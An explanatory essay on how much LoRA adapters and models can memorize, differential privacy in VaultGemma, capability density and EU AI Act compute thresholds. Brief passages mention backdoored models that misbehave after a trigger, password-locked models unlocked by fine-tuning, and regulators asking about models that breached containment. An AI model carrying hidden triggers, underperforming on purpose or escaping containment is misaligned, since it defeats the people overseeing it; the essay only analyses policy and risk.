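People often publish an adapter without its base model, and they may have trained it on clinical notes, customer conversations or other private data. The adapter's size limits how much of this data it can reveal. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much adapters store in practice by training them on random token sequences, as Morris and colleagues had done with whole models. The table gives their results after 256,000 training steps, using a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters. A LoRA adapter's rank determines how many parameters it adds to each weight matrix.

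| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Adapters in the MLP layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of nearly the same size in the attention layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger model, they stored more than four times as much. Tan and colleagues point out that an adapter in an MLP layer directly changes the model's internal activity at a position, while one in an attention layer acts only through averages over earlier positions.

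The frozen model also affects how much an adapter can store, through its output scale rather than what it has learned. An adapter attached to a network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding a single trainable number to scale the outputs raised the figure to 3.23, compared with 2.96 for a pretrained model with the same addition. Taking 0.71 as the adapter's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four.

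A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it can't hold more than 80 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, the lowest rate in the main experiments with Qwen2.5, it would hold 10 megabytes, enough for 3 million random eight-digit numbers. The amount stored was still rising when those experiments ended. A hospital that shares such an adapter can therefore be certain that it doesn't contain a terabyte of incompressible patient data, but can't rule out that it contains a particular patient's number.

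The training method strongly affects whether an adapter stores a particular secret. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B to read a field from a made-up personnel record in the prompt. Among the training examples, they hid questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose random answers appeared nowhere in the prompt. The adapter could get these right only by storing the answers.

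Supervised training stored 92% of the bits of the two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits of the eight-digit ones. An eight-digit secret takes about 26 bits. The adapter stored 4.5 of them when the secret appeared once in the training set, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. (Training went through the set three times.)

Reinforcement learning stored no bits of any secret. The model learned only from rewards for answers it had produced itself, and it hardly ever produced a secret by chance. It made 1,536 attempts at a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, and at most 10 were right.

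This doesn't make reinforcement learning safe for private data in general. In another experiment, both methods brought the model to about 94% accuracy on three-digit addition. Supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. The model could already solve most of these problems, so it often produced the exact training answer and got a reward for it. A secret that a model is likely to guess could get into the weights the same way.

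Lack of room explains none of these differences. All 36 eight-digit secrets together take less than 1,000 bits, and the adapter had 2.2 million parameters. Counting bits could prove that a model doesn't hold one such secret only if the model had just a single 16-bit parameter.

### Protecting a single record

Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training procedure M, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

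Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record and any set E of possible results. E might be all the models that reveal a certain patient's number. The inequality then means that including the patient's record can make such a model at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a very small allowance δ. With ε = 2, the factor is 7.4.

This also limits how well anyone can reconstruct a record. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves that if δ is zero, an attacker who sees the model succeeds with a probability of at most

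e^ε × κ,

where κ is the chance of success for the best guess without the model. The bound holds even if the attacker already knows every other record in the dataset. For a random eight-digit number, κ is 1 in 100 million, so with ε = 2 the attacker's chance is at most 7.4 in 100 million. The model can make the number at most 2.9 bits easier to guess. Model size does not appear in the inequality, so the guarantee is the same for a thousand parameters as for a trillion.

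The bound is weaker if some values are common. Suppose a fifth of all records contain the same value. Then κ is at least 0.2, and with ε = 2 the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't rule out an attack that reconstructs a rare record. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing each attack with the chance that the same guess would have been right anyway.

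Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in this way from the start. For every sequence in a batch, the training procedure calculates how the sequence would change the weights and shrinks the change if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise, which hides the effect of any one sequence, while patterns that many sequences share add up and remain visible. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The developers tested about a million passages from the training data, using 50 tokens of each as the prompt and the next 50 as the continuation, and found no exact or approximate memorization. They did find memorization in every Gemma model they compared that had been trained without differential privacy.

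VaultGemma has as many parameters as the model with the 125 million keys, so counting bits alone can't rule out that it contains a particular key. But the guarantee limits an attacker's chance of recovering a random 128-bit key that appears in only one training sequence to about 1 in 9 billion.

The guarantee doesn't put a useful limit on the total, though. It allows 2.9 bits for each of the roughly 13 billion training sequences, or 37 billion bits in total, which is more than twice what the model's weights can hold at 16 bits per parameter. Neither a limit on the total nor a guarantee for each item implies the other.

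VaultGemma's guarantee weakens quickly when a sequence is repeated, because each copy counts as a separate record. Some documents may appear up to seven times in its training data. For seven copies, the factor of e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and the bound for a random eight-digit number rises from 7.4 in 100 million to about 1.2%. For ten copies, the bound exceeds 100%, so someone whose telephone number is on ten web pages has no guarantee, although the actual risk may be much lower.

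The protection also makes the model less accurate. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while an ordinary Gemma model of the same size answered 40%. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some loss is unavoidable, because the procedure can't distinguish an obscure public fact from a private one if each appears only once. Feldman's theorem also suggests a conflict between privacy and accuracy, because it shows how much accuracy can depend on storing single examples.

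Models trained this way may also replace facts they missed with false ones. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They had it write articles on the same topics and checked the claims automatically. For topics in AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so with ε = 8 it seems to have gained nothing from the articles. When they varied how often a fact appeared, the privately trained models learned it only after several repetitions, and under the strictest guarantees they did not learn it at any frequency tested.

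## Can model size bound risk?

A model with one billion 16-bit parameters can't leak a billion random 128-bit encryption keys, because it has room for only about 125 million, so limiting its size also limits this harm. A size limit can rule out another harm only if causing that harm requires more information than a model under the limit can hold, even after compressing the information as far as possible, and none of it can come from outside the weights. If the limit leaves room for a useful language model, that capacity will be billions of bits.

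### Which harms need a lot of storage

Very few harms need that much. In the table, unfamiliar English counts as 3.7 bits per token and longer texts as one bit per character. The parameter figures cover only the target, not the model's general knowledge of language.

| Harm | What the weights would have to hold | Bits | 16-bit parameters needed | Force of a size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a whole training set word for word | 15 trillion tokens | 55 trillion | 3.5 trillion | Strong |
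| Leaking a billion people's telephone numbers | a billion random ten-digit numbers | 33 billion | 2.1 billion | Strong for the full list, none for part of it |
| Advising on a whole specialist literature | 25,000 papers of 40,000 characters | 1 billion | 63 million | None for a useful language model |
| Reproducing one novel | 440,000 characters | 440,000 | 27,500 | None |
| Explaining one dangerous procedure | ten pages of text | 20,000 | 1,250 | None |
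| Misbehaving after a trigger | five tokens and a switch | 98 | 7 | None |
| Leaking one person's telephone number | ten random digits | 33 | 3 | None |
| Breaking into computers | a skill | unknown | unknown | None that anyone can prove |

A size limit works best against harms that need a very large number of independent facts, and even then it limits only their scale. A model with one billion parameters could still hold the telephone numbers of 480 million people. Three such models could hold three times as many, so limiting the size of each model does not limit how much one person can store.

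People who propose limits on AI are usually worried about harms such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, which depend on procedures and skills. A procedure is too short for a size limit to exclude. Nobody knows the minimum number of bits a skill requires, so a limit meant to exclude one would have to be based on how large models have needed to be in practice to have that skill.

### The size a skill needs keeps falling

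That experience goes out of date quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much ability developers get out of each parameter. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂ / N,

where N is its actual number of parameters and N̂ is its effective number, meaning the number a reference model would need to get the same test score. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3.

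Nobody has trained reference models of every size, so they estimated N̂ in stages:

1. They trained small reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters on varying amounts of text. For each, they measured the codelength of worked answers to test questions, and they fitted a formula that predicts this codelength from the number of parameters and training tokens.
2. Models this small do little better than guessing on most of the tests. To link codelength to scores, Xiao and colleagues therefore used larger open models that other developers had trained, and fitted an S-shaped curve.
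3. For any other model, they worked backwards from its score to a codelength, and from there to the size of a reference model trained on one trillion tokens.

Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open base models using five tests of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, or every 3.5 months according to a later version of the research. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model released four months earlier. Tsinghua University, where part of the team works, credits such gains to better architectures, training algorithms and data. The team also found that shrinking an existing model by pruning or distillation usually lowered its density.

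At a doubling time of 3.5 months, density grows by a factor of 11 in a year. If a law allowed models of up to 7 billion parameters, a year later it would permit abilities that had previously taken about 75 billion. To hold abilities at the level the law first allowed, legislators would have to cut the limit to about 650 million parameters, and cut it again the following year.

The exact rate is doubtful, however. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard tests. This is a tenfold reduction over at least two years, but the law predicts a reduction of more than a hundredfold. An even smaller model might match the 2023 model, but this example supports only a large reduction, not the full rate.

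The method also has weaknesses. It extrapolates a formula from models with fewer than a billion parameters to much larger ones, and near the top of the S-shaped curve, a tiny difference in score becomes a huge difference in effective size. Xiao and colleagues point out that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. But the steady gains of open models of a given size on GPQA Diamond support the same conclusion.

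### What small models still lack

Small models have not caught up on obscure facts, and recall per parameter has hardly changed over time. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* explains this by dividing a model's parameters into three parts, for facts, skills and language. Better training shrinks the parts for skills and language, but the part for facts can't shrink below the information in those facts. The division is conceptual, and the parts are not separate blocks in the network. It also implies that storing skills more efficiently should free some space for facts, so recall could still improve a little at a fixed model size.

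Small models match older large ones on MMLU, which tests a good deal of knowledge. But MMLU covers subjects that many textbooks and websites explain, so its facts are relatively few and appear often in training data. Small models fall short on facts that appear rarely, and large models do too. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably give the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

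Small model size is a weak safety barrier. A small model running offline will get many rare details wrong, and someone who relies on it for a long and delicate procedure may fail because of those errors. But this protection lasts only as long as nobody supplies the correct details another way.

### Help from outside the weights

A search tool can give a model information that its weights don't store. The model writes a query, a program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model reads them before it answers. Forty bits are enough to single out one page among a trillion, so the model needs far less information to find a page than the page contains. A prompt with 100,000 tokens of unfamiliar English carries about 370,000 bits, and the next search can replace them with others. The size of the internet, rather than the size of the weights, therefore sets the upper limit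 on what the system can draw on.

Tests confirm that retrieval makes up for missing knowledge. For example, the smaller AliceAI model with search beat the larger one without it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites research by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that models could not reliably recall. O'Brien and colleagues found that documents a user pastes into the prompt work the same way for their filtered models.

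Other tools replace skills. For example, a model that can write and run a short program doesn't need to do long calculations in its own layers.

Long written reasoning gives a model more steps in which to use the information it already has, but adds none from outside. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications. A network with a fixed number of layers may not be able to finish them before it has to produce the first digit of the answer. If it writes down intermediate results, it needs only a rule for carrying and a 100-entry table of single-digit products, which takes fewer than 700 bits.

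Xiao and colleagues describe such extra "thinking" as crucial for complex reasoning. It also favours small models, because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With the same amount of computation, a 7-billion-parameter model can write about ten times as much as a 70-billion-parameter one.

Search and written reasoning don't turn a poor model into a good one. To benefit from a search, a model has to recognize what it doesn't know, understand what it finds and notice when a source is wrong. To benefit from writing out its reasoning, it has to make few enough mistakes that they don't accumulate. But developers keep fitting these skills into fewer parameters. A size limit would therefore restrict the facts a model can store, which it can look up anyway, more than its ability to use them.

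### Size in the EU's AI Act

The European Union nevertheless mentions model size in its AI Act of 2024. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, to document the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, indicates that models have this generality if they have "at least a billion of parameters" and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision.

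Stricter duties, including safety tests, incident reports and cybersecurity, apply to models with "systemic risk". The number of parameters is one of several criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission can use to designate such a model, so being small doesn't by itself rule out designation.

In practice, the Commission has moved from parameters to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For ordinary large language models, they estimate compute as

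C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The Commission prefers compute because it combines size and data in a single number, and chose 10^23 as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the research models behind the lower one were unrepresentative.

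The guidelines list the models that informed the choice, without naming them. Two of them show how much the change matters:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| Model C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

A parameter threshold of one billion would instead have selected only Model A. Model A can store six times as many bits as Model C at the same precision, so the compute threshold does not directly track capacity. The compute threshold may still be the better guide to ability, because training a small model on far more text is one way to raise its capability density, and a parameter threshold ignores that extra training.

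The EU AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 70B, which can write out the first *Harry Potter* novel, falls below it, at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the Commission's formula. The threshold isn't meant to detect copying, but this example shows that compute is a poor guide to what a model has stored.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law that took effect in July, notes that the amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not roll back anything already in force. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026)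 gives 10^23 FLOP as the current indicative figure for general-purpose models.

The figure of 10^25 is under more pressure to change. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk.

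Enforcement has meanwhile turned to what models do. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model breached containment. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

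### Thresholds as filters

A size threshold can help testers choose which models to examine closely, even if it doesn't bound risk. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a threshold selects 100 models that include 9 of the 10. Testers then examine 100 models instead of 1,000 and miss one dangerous model. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm that model could do.

Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before they finish training, when nobody can test the model yet. The Commission asks only for an estimate accurate to within 30%. It thinks that listing every ability that makes a model general-purpose would be unworkable, and it wants a condition that small companies can check easily.

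The thresholds also allow exceptions in both directions, so a model's final classification can depend on other evidence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that 10^23 FLOP is not an absolute rule. A model above it may be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and a model below it may still qualify. A company whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks but can argue that the model lacks the abilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, for example after an alert from the scientific panel.

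The case against thresholds is that the filter misses too much and gets worse with time. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes rapidly. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Several of its counting rules leave out things that can make a model more capable:

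- Distillation can give a small model much of what a large one has learned, but the European Commission does not count the compute that went into training the large one. Generating private training data with it does count.
- Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration, which was often enough to unlock a password-locked model, uses almost none.
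- The thresholds concern training, so they don't reflect the search tools and long reasoning that a model uses after its release.

Lowering the threshold would catch more small models, but the number of models to examine would grow quickly. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. There is also a reason to raise the 10^25 threshold as the most advanced models improve, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with them. But a given dangerous ability appears first in the largest models and later in small ones that cost much less to train, so a threshold that rises with the most advanced models will eventually miss small models that have that ability.

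Thresholds are therefore most defensible for finding new abilities, which are likely to appear first in models trained with a lot of compute. Once testers find a dangerous ability in one of these models, they have a reason to look for it in smaller models, whatever their training compute. The Commission has left room for this by saying it may in future use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. Before relying on a low score, testers would have to give the model the tools, documents and fine-tuning that real users could add, since a small model that fails on its own may succeed with them.
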